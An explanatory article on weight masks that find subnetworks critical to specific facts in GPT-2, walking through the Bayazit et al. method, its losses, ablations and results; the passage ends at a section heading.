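# Weight masks that isolate subnetworks critical to individual facts in language models

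## What does it mean for part of a network to be critical to a fact?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the words "The capital of France is", a well-trained model assigns most of the probability to "Paris", although nobody entered that fact as a record. Training adjusted the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until predictions like this one came out right. The prediction depends on those weights, but nobody can tell how just by looking at them.

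A knowledge-critical subnetwork is a small set of weights whose removal suppresses chosen facts and leaves the model's other abilities nearly unchanged. The term comes from *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2024), in which Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues searched for such sets in OpenAI's GPT-2 models. They found each set by training a weight mask, a list with a one for each weight in the subnetwork and a zero for every other weight. Setting the subnetwork's weights to zero removes it and yields the remaining model.

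### The parts of a language model

GPT-2, like most language models since, is a transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). The vectors pass through a stack of transformer blocks (twelve in GPT-2 small), each of which computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. After the last block, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

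A weight is a single number in one of the network's matrices, and it sets how strongly one quantity affects another. GPT-2 small has about 117 million parameters, nearly all of them weights. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, so each neuron has many weights.

Every block in GPT-2 small contains two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text. It has twelve attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights, which determine which earlier tokens the head draws on and what it copies from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer handles each position separately. One matrix feeds 3,072 neurons, and a second matrix carries their outputs back into the position's vector. To complete "A cafe is a type of", the model needs both sublayers. At least one attention head has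 to bring information about "cafe" to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

A mask can switch off whole matrices, attention heads, neurons or single weights, and the choice affects what a search can find. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue for masking single weights. They see a neuron as little more than a wire that carries a value, so two functions can share it while using different weights to compute that value. Bayazit and colleagues add that one neuron often takes part in several unrelated behaviours, so removing it damages all of them. But they also warn that choosing freely among millions of individual weights can be noisy and can overfit, so they tried both weight masks and neuron masks, which keep or remove all of a neuron's weights together.

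### Turning a fact into a measurement

Researchers represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital-of, Paris) or (house, IsA, building). A template turns the triple into a sentence, such as "A house is a building", and deleting the object leaves the prompt "A house is a ___". The probability the model assigns to "building" in the blank measures how well it recalls the fact. Most studies use only single-token objects, which keeps the measurement simple.

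Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, made this kind of test standard. They count a model as knowing a fact if it fills the gap correctly. On some 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, BERT-large ranked the correct object first for 32.3% of facts, averaged over relations, and among the top ten for around 60%. A baseline that ignored the subject and ranked the most frequent objects for each relation scored 22.0%, so a model can get a fair number of answers right without knowing anything about the subject. Petroni and colleagues also point out that BERT may have learned which names tend to occur together in text. The scores could also be too low, because a different wording sometimes gets a better answer, so they treat the result for any one template as a lower bound on what the model knows.

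Bayazit and colleagues mainly use perplexity, which is finer than a count of right answers. For *n* facts whose correct tokens receive probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

For one fact, perplexity reduces to 1/*p*. If the model gives "building" a probability of 0.02 after "A house is a", the perplexity is 50, the same as for a uniform choice among 50 words. If removing some weights cuts the probability to 0.002, perplexity rises to 500. For several facts, the formula gives the geometric mean of their individual perplexities. Two facts with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005 have perplexities of 2 and 200, and a combined perplexity of 20.

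The facts in the GPT-2 study come from WordNet, a lexical database that records, for instance, that a chorizo is a kind of sausage, and from ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense statements such as "a fruit can be eaten". GPT-2 small starts at a perplexity of 51.9 on the eleven WordNet facts grouped around "building", equivalent to a typical probability of 1.9% for the correct word. On the twelve around "magnitude" it starts at 299.9, or about 0.3%. Guessing evenly across GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 50,000, so the model has learned something about these words, but its knowledge of them is weak. Larger models do better. On 19 facts around "location", perplexity starts at 198.0 in GPT-2 small and 81.4 in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

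All these values are for favourable wordings. For every triple, Bayazit and colleagues chose the template with the lowest perplexity, to work with knowledge the model could already express. On the other templates, GPT-2 small's average perplexity for target facts was 3,231.

They also report token rank, the position of the correct word when the whole vocabulary is sorted by probability. The average over the seven WordNet groups in GPT-2 small is about 45, though a few very badly predicted facts can raise such an average. Perplexity rises when a model spreads its probability more evenly, even if the correct word still ranks first, whereas rank gets worse only when other words overtake the correct one.

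### Suppression, maintenance, sparsity

Bayazit and colleagues illustrate their definition with the triple (cafe, IsA, restaurant). The original model completes "A cafe is a type of" with "restaurant". Under the suppression criterion, removing a knowledge-critical subnetwork should stop the model from doing this. The maintenance criterion covers other facts and ordinary language, so the remaining model should still complete "A car is a" with "vehicle" and "It is closely" with "related". The sparsity criterion requires removing as few weights as possible, since a larger set could include weights unrelated to cafes. Sparsity is the share of maskable weights left outside the subnetwork, so 98.6% sparsity means the mask removes 1.4% of them. In the experiments, the target is a group of 11 to 40 connected triples, and the training loss has a term for each criterion.

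Suppression alone is too easy to achieve, since setting every weight in the model to zero would stop it from predicting "restaurant" or anything else. Training a mask only to suppress a fact does not favor removing just the relevant weights over removing many others too. Bayazit and colleagues tested the effect of dropping parts of the maintenance requirement, and the table gives the resulting average change in GPT-2 small's perplexity over three WordNet groups.

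| Training of the mask | Weights removed | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requirements | 1.4% | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Control facts unprotected | 0.2% | +21,141.1 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |
| Ordinary text unprotected | 0.8% | +259.8 | +9.0 | +25.9 |
| No suppression | 0.5% | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |

In the second row, perplexity on the control facts, which the mask should leave alone, rises by nearly 1,700 from about 73. The typical probability of a correct answer therefore falls from 1.4% to less than 0.1%. Performance on general text hardly drops, because the training still protected it. The mask has apparently broken the model's handling of sentences of the form "an X is a Y", and it uses only a seventh as many weights as the mask trained to spare other facts. A test on the target facts alone would miss this damage, and the mask would look very successful.

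A subnetwork is critical to a fact only relative to what the experimenters checked. To avoid leaking information about the targets, Bayazit and colleagues excluded from the control facts every triple that shares an entity with any of the target groups. This also excluded the facts most closely related to the targets. If the mask for (cafe, IsA, restaurant) also damaged other knowledge about cafes, the control facts would not reveal it.

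### Needing, storing, and storing nothing else

A successful mask supports the claim that the model needs certain weights to express a fact, meaning to produce the right word when prompted. It takes more evidence to show that those weights store the fact, and more still to show that they store only that fact.

If an attention head brings information about "cafe" to the end of the prompt, removing that head may stop the model from answering "restaurant", even if the association between the two words is intact in an MLP layer. The model needs the head to answer, but it would be odd to say that the head stores the fact. Conversely, if a model stores the same association in two places, removing only one copy might change nothing, so a test that removes one at a time would miss both.

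Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, separate some of these questions by defining necessity, sufficiency and specificity for attention heads and MLP neurons. Components are necessary if switching them off destroys the answer. To test sufficiency, they replace the subject of the prompt with placeholder letters, so that "France" becomes "xx" and the prompt no longer identifies the fact. They then run the model on this damaged prompt while inserting the outputs that the selected components produced on the intact one. If the right answer returns, the components carried enough information to produce it. Components are specific if neither intervention affects other facts, or the same fact in another question format.

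Sufficiency is evidence that a component stores a fact, but it isn't proof, because a component near the end of the network could pass the test by carrying an answer that earlier layers had already retrieved. Specificity can only be tested on a finite list of other facts and formats, so more tests can strengthen the evidence that a set of weights serves one fact and nothing else, but they can't prove it.

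In practice, a subnetwork can also produce a fact without being needed for it. In a side experiment, Bayazit and colleagues trained a mask to find a subnetwork that could express the target facts on its own, using just 0.2% of the maskable weights. Removing those weights from the full model raised perplexity on the target facts by 154.0 on average, but also raised perplexity on the control facts by 83.5, with wide variation between runs. They suspect that such weights may compute a function that yields the right words but that the full model does not rely on for those facts.

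### Earlier searches for subnetworks

Interest in subnetworks grew out of pruning, which means deleting weights from a trained network to make it smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. Pruning can remove more than 90% of a network's weights without loss of accuracy. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) asked whether the smaller network could have been trained alone from the start. They trained image classifiers, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and trained again. Subnetworks 10–20% of the original size, or smaller, matched the full network's accuracy in the same number of training steps or fewer. The same subnetworks did much worse when they started from new random values. The hypothesis is that large untrained networks contain such trainable subnetworks, called "winning tickets". In *A Survey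 of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider it well supported but note that the field lacks an agreed experimental setting. The hypothesis is about whether a subnetwork can learn, and doesn't directly address where a trained model stores a fact.

To study what a trained model already contains, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, froze BERT's weights and trained a mask, together with a small output layer, to find a subnetwork that could perform a linguistic task. The subnetwork here is the part the mask keeps. For dependency parsing, which works out the grammatical links between words, the subnetworks scored 86.9, against 54.3 when Cao and colleagues first replaced the weights of BERT's main layers with random ones. That gap is good evidence that the subnetworks relied on something BERT had learned. The gap was much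 smaller on part-of-speech tagging, 93.4 against 87.5, because the word alone is often enough to predict the tag and the random model kept BERT's word vectors. The comparison shows why a mask that works is weak evidence that a model contains some knowledge until someone has run the same search on a model without it.

Csordás and colleagues came closer to the later work on facts, because they also examined what a network loses when weights are removed. They trained networks to perform two separate additions, learned a mask for the weights that one addition needed, and then inverted the mask to delete those weights. In a recurrent network (one that processes its input step by step), this cut accuracy on that addition from 100% to 2% and left the other at 100%. In image classifiers, they also found weights whose removal mainly harmed a single class. Without the weights for "airplane", the classifier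 tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

Siyu Ren and Kenny Zhu applied network pruning to relational knowledge in *Specializing Pre-trained Language Models for Better Relational Reasoning via Network Pruning* (2022). Bayazit and colleagues consider it the work most similar to their own, and describe its subnetworks as coarse, encoding large portions of ConceptNet. They instead search for subnetworks critical to a few dozen triples at most, and test each one by removing it from the model.

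## How is a mask over the weights learned?

Bayazit and colleagues freeze the model's weights, which ordinary training would change, and train a second set of numbers, one for each weight, that determine which weights to remove. They can't try every possible mask, because a thousand weights already allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ masks and GPT-2 small has tens of millions of weights to choose from. Instead, they use gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It calculates how a small change in each trainable number would affect the loss, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers it.

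A mask entry is either zero or one, so gradient descent can't adjust it in small steps. Csordás and colleagues keep the mask binary and estimate the gradients indirectly, a technique Bayazit and colleagues also use. Fractional entries would allow small steps, but Csordás and colleagues point out that they could rescale the weights and so change the function the network computes, when the aim is to find a part of the network that already exists.

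### From a trainable number to a zero or a one

Each maskable weight θ gets a trainable number *l*, called a logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid function, σ(*l*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), turns the logit into the probability that the weight belongs to the subnetwork. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.95 and a logit of −3 gives 0.05. Every training step uses these probabilities to draw a new zero or one for each weight.

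The draw works by adding noise to the logit. For each weight, the program picks two random numbers *U*₁ and *U*₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{l + \epsilon}{\tau}\right), \qquad \epsilon = -\ln\left(\frac{\ln U_1}{\ln U_2}\right).$$

The noise ε follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. The temperature τ controls how abruptly *s* moves from 0 to 1 as the noisy logit *l* + ε crosses zero. The mask entry *m* is 1 if *s* is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. At any temperature, *s* exceeds 0.5 exactly when *l* + ε is positive, and Csordás and colleagues prove that this happens with probability σ(*l*). The remaining model uses (1 − *m*)θ in place of θ, so *m* = 1 sets the weight to zero.

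For example, a weight might have a logit of −0.2, which gives the starting probability of 0.45 used in the GPT-2 experiments. If the two random numbers are 0.5 and 0.3, the noise is 0.55 and the noisy logit is 0.35. At a temperature of 1, *s* is then 0.59, which is above the threshold, so the remaining model runs without this weight. If the random numbers on the next step are 0.3 and 0.5, the noise is −0.55, *s* is 0.32, and the weight stays in the remaining model.

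The threshold causes trouble when the program calculates gradients. Moving *s* from 0.59 to 0.60 leaves the mask entry at 1, so the slope is zero and gives no hint about which way to move the logit. The straight-through estimator gets around this by using the thresholded value to compute the model's predictions and the smooth value *s* to compute the gradients:

$$m = \left[\mathbb{1}_{s>0.5} - s\right]_{\text{detach}} + s.$$

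The first term in the bracket is 1 if *s* is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and "detach" means that the program treats the bracket as a constant. In the first draw, the bracket equals 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, and adding *s* gives exactly 1. When the program differentiates the formula, only the last *s* contributes to the derivative, and it varies smoothly with the logit.

Suppose that in this step the loss rises at a rate of 0.05 per unit as the weight's value in the remaining model increases. A smaller value would therefore help, and removal takes the weight from 0.3 down to 0. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is

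$$0.05 \times (-0.3) \times 0.59 \times 0.41 \approx -0.0036.$$

The factor −0.3 is the effect of the mask entry on the weight's value, and 0.59 × 0.41 is the slope of the sigmoid at this point. The result is negative, so gradient descent raises the logit to lower the loss. If the loss had fallen as the weight increased, gradient descent would have lowered the logit.

How far a logit moves at each step depends on the optimizer. Bayazit and colleagues use AdamW with a learning rate of 0.2. AdamW divides each logit's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a logit whose gradients keep pointing the same way moves by roughly 0.2 per step, however small those gradients are. At the full learning rate, a single step could take the example weight's logit from −0.2 to the threshold. Steps are smaller at the start because the learning rate climbs from almost zero over the first tenth of training.

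The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of a small change in a weight, while the mask can only remove the weight completely. To make it more stable, Csordás and colleagues typically draw four to eight masks at each step and apply them to different parts of the batch. After training, they drop the noise and set the mask to 1 for every weight whose probability σ(*l*) is above 0.5, and to 0 for the rest. They found that nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 by then, so this last step changes little.

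Bayazit and colleagues train their neuron masks by the same procedure.

### Where the search begins

Bayazit and colleagues learn logits for only some of the model's parameters. They leave out the token embedding and output matrices, the layer-normalization parameters and all the biases, because earlier work had found no advantage in masking them. They also leave out the lower half of the transformer blocks, after testing different choices of layers. In GPT-2 small, that leaves the attention and MLP matrices of six blocks, or about 42 million weights, and sparsity is measured as a share of these weights.

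All the logits start at the value that gives a probability of 0.45. Bayazit and colleagues therefore expect the search to start with an empty subnetwork and a complete remaining model. By their formulas, this is true only without noise, when 0.45 falls below the threshold for every weight and the mask is all zeros. With noise, each weight has a 45% chance of being removed, so the model in the first pass would lack about 19 million of its 42 million maskable weights and would probably produce nonsense.

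A remark about the sparsity loss suggests that the noisy description is closer to what happens. Bayazit and colleagues did not test their method without this loss, because the search then gets stuck at its initial sparsity. Since the loss makes subnetworks smaller, removing it could easily leave the search stuck with nearly half the weights removed, but could hardly trap it at an empty subnetwork. If so, training starts from a large random set of weights and shrinks it, and some weights in the final mask could remain only because training had little reason to remove them.

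Csordás and colleagues start much closer to the full model. In their masks, a one marks a weight to keep, and each weight starts with a 90% chance of being kept. The equivalent here would be a starting probability of 0.1, or a logit of about −2.2. One advantage of starting near the threshold is that the sigmoid is steepest there, so the losses can quickly move a mask probability in either direction.

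### The four losses

The loss has one term for suppression, two for maintenance and one for sparsity. The first three compare probability distributions over the vocabulary, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution *q* and a model's distribution *p*, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \parallel p) = \sum_{v} q_v \ln\frac{q_v}{p_v},$$

where *v* runs over all tokens. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

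For suppression, the reference is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/*V*. The remaining model processes a target prompt such as "A cafe is a type of", and the loss measures how far its prediction is from complete indifference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = \sum_{v=1}^{V} \frac{1}{V} \ln\frac{1/V}{p_v}.$$

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of four tokens assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first token contributes 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.7) = −0.26 to the loss, and each of the others contributes 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.1) = 0.23, for a total of 0.43 nats. If removing some weights flattens the prediction to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.05 nats, even though the first token is still the most likely.

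This calculation doesn't depend on which token is correct. If the correct token were one of those at 0.1, the loss would still be 0.43 nats, and a uniform prediction would raise that token's probability to 0.25. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the correct one gets only 1/50,257 of the weight. Much of the loss comes from the thousands of tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability in that position, and training reduces the loss by making them more likely.

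The gradients show the same effect. For each token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score is *p*ᵥ − 1/*V*, so training pushes a token's score down in proportion to how far its probability exceeds the uniform probability 1/*V*. If the correct word has a probability of 2% after a target prompt and another word has 30%, training pushes the wrong word down about fifteen times as hard as the right one. This example is realistic, since GPT-2 small typically gives the correct word less than 2% on the target facts.

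The loss therefore flattens the whole prediction, and it lowers the probability of the correct word only because that word is one of many above the uniform level. The perplexity that Bayazit and colleagues report afterwards depends only on the correct word. In GPT-2, flattening the prediction usually raises this perplexity, because the uniform level is about 0.002% and the correct words start far above it. A flat target is also more practical than simply driving down the probability of the correct word, because the loss has a minimum of zero and doesn't favor any particular wrong answer.

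The maintenance losses take the original model's prediction as the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{original model} \parallel \text{remaining model}\big).$$

One loss covers the control facts, and another covers ordinary text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both compare the masked model's predictions with the original model's, giving the most weight to tokens to which the original model assigned high probability. If a control prediction changed from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the loss would be 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 3 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.18 nats. Because these losses use the original model's predictions as the reference instead of the correct answers, they also preserve its mistakes.

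The sparsity loss is the mean density, which is the average of σ(*l*) over all *N* maskable weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(l_i).$$

The sparsity penalty uses the mask's probabilities rather than its zeros and ones. A weight with a probability of 0.45 therefore adds almost as much to the loss as one with 0.55, although only the second belongs to the subnetwork once the noise is removed. The penalty steadily pushes down the logits of undecided weights. At a logit of −5, the noise selects a weight in only 0.7% of draws, and the push is nearly zero. Csordás and colleagues penalize the sum of the logits instead, which keeps the push constant.

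### How the losses are weighted

Bayazit and colleagues add up the four terms with fixed weights for the first three:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{control facts}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}.$$

The sparsity weight λ is 2 for the first half of training, then rises steadily to 3. This leaves time to find the weights that matter before the pressure to shrink the mask is strongest.

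The loss weights set the trade-off between the terms. In the four-token example, a model that leaves every prediction unchanged has a loss of 1.5 × 0.43 = 0.64 from the target facts and zero from the control facts. Flattening both the target and control predictions lowers the total to 0.075 + 0.184 = 0.259, and flattening only the target predictions lowers it to 0.075. The combined loss is therefore lowest when the damage is selective, but it is still lower with indiscriminate damage than with none. If no set of model weights separated the target facts from the control facts, training could still lower the loss by harming both.

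The penalty on subnetwork size is comparatively weak. At the final value of λ, adding another 1% of the maskable weights to the subnetwork raises the loss by 0.03, which 0.02 nats of extra suppression would offset. Removing about 425,000 more weights would therefore lower the loss overall if it flattened the target predictions by slightly more than that. The 1.4% that the method removes on average in GPT-2 small partly reflects this weak penalty, so it does not measure the smallest set of weights whose removal would suppress the facts. With a higher λ, the same search would presumably return smaller subnetworks and suppress the facts less.

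### Facts for the mask to suppress and to spare

Bayazit and colleagues built each target group by walking at random through a database of triples. They picked a starting word and followed links for up to three steps, up to more general words and down to more specific ones. From "fruit" in ConceptNet, the first step reaches (fruit, ReceivesAction, eaten) and (wine, MadeOf, fruit), and the next leads from wine to (champagne, IsA, wine). They kept only triples whose object is a single token. This produced seven groups of 11 to 19 triples from WordNet, all using the relation IsA, and three groups of 36 to 40 triples from ConceptNet, each with 12 to 15 relations.

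They then applied two filters to the groups. One is meant to keep a subject from having several objects, because the probability of any single answer is hard to interpret when a prompt has more than one right answer. In the WordNet groups, every triple has a different subject. In ConceptNet, some triples share a subject, and the 36 triples around "sun" have only 11 subjects across 12 relations.

The other filter limits how many triples in a group can share an object. Without it, a mask could do well by suppressing one or two words everywhere. Some repetition remains, as the 19 triples around "location" have only 7 different objects. A mask that made a few words such as "region" generally less likely would look fairly successful on that group, even if it didn't affect the link between each subject and its object.

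The templates that turn triples into sentences can produce awkward wording, such as "A delineation is a type of drawing", "A wine comprises of a fruit" and "A jogging requires an energy". WordNet also distinguishes between the senses of a word, so its entry for "map" refers to one specific meaning, but the prompt contains only the word. For each triple, Bayazit and colleagues chose the wording that was easiest for the model, so the template can differ between triples in a group and between models.

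WordNet provides 9,751 control facts for training and 50 for validation, and ConceptNet provides 5,455 and 606. All groups from the same database share one set of control facts. The main measure of side effects on other WordNet knowledge therefore uses 50 facts, which is enough to reveal general damage but could easily miss damage to a particular topic.

Every training step uses the whole target group, along with a sample of control facts and a sample of text. For GPT-2 small, the samples contain 250 control facts and ten passages of 512 tokens each. Training takes 40,000 steps on one A100 GPU, so it goes through the WordNet control facts about a thousand times. Training GPT-2 medium or GPT-2 large takes 50,000 steps on three GPUs. The target facts have no held-out set, so results on them show how a mask affects the exact sentences it was trained on.

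### Choosing a checkpoint

Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the mask, and the last one isn't always the best. Bayazit and colleagues choose among them using limits on the change in perplexity. They start with the strictest limits on side effects and loosen them only if no checkpoint qualifies.

| Round | Target facts, at least | Control facts, at most | Ordinary text, at most |
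|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +35 | +5 | +1 |
| 2 | +40 | +7 | +2 |
| 3 | +40 | +10 | +3 |
| 4 | +50 | +15 | +4 |

Each round allows more damage to everything else, and from the second round on, it also requires more damage to the target facts. If no checkpoint passes the fourth round, Bayazit and colleagues use the last checkpoint. This must have happened in some of the reported runs, because in one of the three runs on the "building" group, perplexity on the target facts rose by only 13.2, below every minimum in the table.

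Selecting a checkpoint for its small side effects makes those effects look somewhat smaller than they would in a typical checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues report the results for control facts on the validation set. If they also used those 50 facts to apply the limits, some of the apparent precision comes from the selection. A third set of control facts, used for neither training nor selection, would give a less biased estimate. The bias can't explain the whole result, though, because the procedure can only select a checkpoint that suppresses the target facts and spares the control facts if training has produced one.

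### Leaving out one loss at a time

The ablation table in the previous section compares the full method with versions that each lack one loss. Bayazit and colleagues ran this comparison with two random seeds on the "communication", "representation" and "location" groups, which are neither the easiest nor the hardest to suppress.

The loss for control facts makes the largest difference. Without it, perplexity rose by at least 1,335 on the control facts in every case, and by at least 16,886 on the target facts. Bayazit and colleagues explain that the suppression loss flattens predictions for relational knowledge in general unless something prevents it. This fits the formula, since the suppression loss contains no information about which answer is right and the target prompts have the same form as thousands of others. The control loss is therefore mostly responsible for making a subnetwork specific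 to its target facts, and the variety of the control facts limits how specific the subnetwork can be.

Protecting the control facts also makes the subnetwork larger. Some of the extra weights may carry associations particular to the target facts. Others may be in the mask because removing them offsets the harm that removing the first group does to control facts. The losses reward both kinds equally, so being in the subnetwork isn't enough to show that a weight is connected to the target facts.

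Without the loss for ordinary text, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by more than two thirds, from 37.7 to 63.6. The damage to control facts was much smaller. Protecting short statements such as "A casserole is a dish" evidently doesn't protect running prose, so the method needs both maintenance losses. Suppression also became less reliable, with changes in target perplexity between −1.5 and +401.7. The difference in averages means little because the full method's own range is so wide, from +74.3 to +834.9, though one would expect a mask with fewer restrictions to suppress the facts better.

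The side effects in both tests far exceeded the loosest limits for choosing a checkpoint. If Bayazit and colleagues applied the same selection rule here, no mask saved at any point in these runs was acceptable. That would rule out the possibility that the unprotected searches found a precise mask early on and lost that precision as training continued.

Without the suppression loss, an empty mask would leave the model unchanged and minimize the other three losses. Training still ended with 0.5% of the maskable weights, about 210,000, in the subnetwork, although no loss favored removing them from the model. These weights were probably so unimportant that neither the maintenance losses nor the weak pressure from the sparsity loss had pushed them out of the subnetwork. Similar leftover weights could make up a noticeable part of the 1.4% that the full method removes.

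Removing this 0.5% slightly improved the model's predictions on both the control and target facts. Bayazit and colleagues think that training had optimized the model for the control facts and that the benefit carried over. This is possible, but the control loss rewards staying close to the original model, not improving on it. The improvement may be a side effect of removing weights that hardly matter. Either way, the result confirms that the full method's large increases on target facts come from the suppression loss, not from masking itself.

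### Training the subnetwork to express the facts

All the losses so far apply to the remaining model. In the expression-only variant, Bayazit and colleagues turn the search around and train the subnetwork itself to produce the target facts. With *m* as the mask and *x* running over the target facts, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{express}} = -\sum_{x} \ln p_{\text{subnetwork}}(x).$$

Here *p* is the probability of the correct word when the model keeps the masked weights but no other maskable ones. This is the side experiment from the previous section. Removing its tiny subnetworks (99.8% sparsity) harmed the model's knowledge of the control facts as well as the target facts, and raised perplexity on ordinary text by 4.0, eight times the increase with the main method.

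The subnetwork can be this small because it still relies on parts of GPT-2 that the mask leaves intact, including the lower six blocks, the token vectors, the biases and the output matrix. Each block only adds to the vectors, so the work of the lower blocks reaches the output even if the upper ones contribute almost nothing. The search only has to find enough weights in the upper half to steer the output towards a dozen or so correct words, and 0.2% of the maskable weights is about 85,000 weights.

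The damage to control facts varied widely, from a rise in perplexity of 234.9 to a fall of 4.2. So the search sometimes found weights that matter little for other facts, and sometimes weights that relational knowledge in general depends on. The expression loss doesn't favor either kind, because it includes no control facts and doesn't measure how the model behaves without the subnetwork.

Bayazit and colleagues also added the expression loss to their four others, so that the subnetwork had to be both necessary for the model to produce the facts and capable of producing them. This solved the problem with the control facts, whose perplexity changed by −0.5 on average. It also suppressed the target facts more strongly, raising their perplexity by 909.2, compared with 378.1 for the main method on the same groups. But the subnetwork grew to 4.3% of the maskable weights, three times the usual size,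 and the increase in perplexity on ordinary text doubled to 1.0.

They take the growth in size as support for their suspicion that the expression loss adds weights the full model doesn't rely on. The figures partly support this, since a subnetwork that only had to be necessary needed far fewer weights. But the smaller subnetwork may cover only the weak points in a longer computation, while the larger one includes more of that computation. Both explanations predict a larger mask, and comparing perplexities after removal can't distinguish them.

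## How much of the target knowledge goes, and how much else stays?

Bayazit and colleagues ran the full method on GPT-2 small for all ten target groups, training three masks for each with different random seeds. On average, the masks remove 1.4% of the maskable weights for WordNet and 0.9% for ConceptNet.

Deleting several hundred thousand weights is likely to harm a model somewhat, whichever weights they are. Bayazit and colleagues therefore compared each trained mask with random masks that remove the same percentage of weights from each module, such as the MLP layer of a particular block. Without this match, random removal could look harmless just because it hit less sensitive parts of the model. The table gives the average changes in perplexity.

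| Facts | Weights removed | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Trained mask | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| WordNet | Random mask | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| ConceptNet | Trained mask | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| ConceptNet | Random mask | +21.0 | +14.6 | +1.5 |

Before any weights are removed, perplexity on WordNet averages 162.4 for the target facts and 73.2 for the control facts. Removing weights at random raises these by 15% and 20%, affecting both kinds of fact about equally. The trained masks multiply perplexity on the target facts by 4.6 and leave it unchanged on the control facts. They also do less harm to performance on ordinary text than random removal does. The weights they remove evidently matter more than average for the target facts and less than average for most other things.

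The result for ConceptNet is similar but proportionally smaller. Perplexity on its target facts rises by 636.4 from 429.0, a factor of 2.5. The evidence that other knowledge survives is better for ConceptNet, though, because it comes from 606 control facts instead of 50.

### What a rise of 590.9 means

Differences in perplexity are hard to interpret because they depend on the starting point. Halving a word's probability doubles its perplexity, which adds 50 to a perplexity of 50 but 300 to a perplexity of 300. Changes in log-probability don't have this problem. On WordNet, the trained masks lower the correct word's average log-probability by 1.1 nats, so the word typically keeps about a third of its former probability (e⁻¹·¹ ≈ 0.33).

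This effect is smaller than the factor of 4.6 suggests, because the groups with the largest perplexities have the most influence on the average. The "magnitude" group alone contributes more than half of the average rise, and without it the average would be 319.9. Results vary widely between groups, as shown below with the lowest and highest of the three seeds in brackets.

| WordNet group | Starting perplexity | Rise with trained masks | Rise with random masks |
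|---|---|---|---|
| building | 51.9 | 62.3 (13.2 to 114.1) | 5.8 |
| communication | 96.3 | 104.8 (61.1 to 165.9) | 5.0 |
| change | 109.7 | 567.2 (38.7 to 1,405.6) | 33.9 |
| statement | 170.2 | 152.5 (53.5 to 248.7) | 15.6 |
| location | 198.0 | 810.5 (469.2 to 1,200.7) | 18.8 |
| representation | 210.7 | 221.8 (115.5 to 334.4) | 48.8 |
| magnitude | 299.9 | 2,216.9 (1,730.7 to 2,665.1) | 41.9 |

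In four of the seven groups, perplexity roughly doubles, so the correct word's probability falls by about half. In the other three, perplexity rises five- to eightfold.

The random seed can affect the result as much as the group of facts does. For the group "change", one mask raised perplexity by 1,405.6 and another by only 38.7. Random masks raised it by 25.7 to 43.3 on the same facts, so the second mask was hardly more critical to them than an arbitrary set of weights.

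The side effects vary much less than the effect on the target facts. None of the 21 WordNet masks raised perplexity by more than 4.0 on the control facts or 1.8 on ordinary text. This is partly because the rule for choosing checkpoints caps the side effects but requires only a modest rise in perplexity on the target facts.

Two of the three strongest results, for "location" and "magnitude", come from groups in which many facts share an object, so these masks may have succeeded by making a few words less likely in general. But groups with more shared objects didn't always show larger effects. Perplexity rose sixfold on average for the 13 "change" facts, which all have different objects, and only doubled for the 16 "communication" facts, which have nine objects between them. To help settle this, researchers could check whether words such as "region" also became less likely in unrelated sentences.

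Individual control facts may have changed by more than the average of −0.2, since gains on some can cancel losses on others. The average rank of the correct word got slightly worse, from 9.7 to 11.1, even though perplexity did not. Random removal worsened the average rank by 2.7 places.

### Forgetting something the model barely knew

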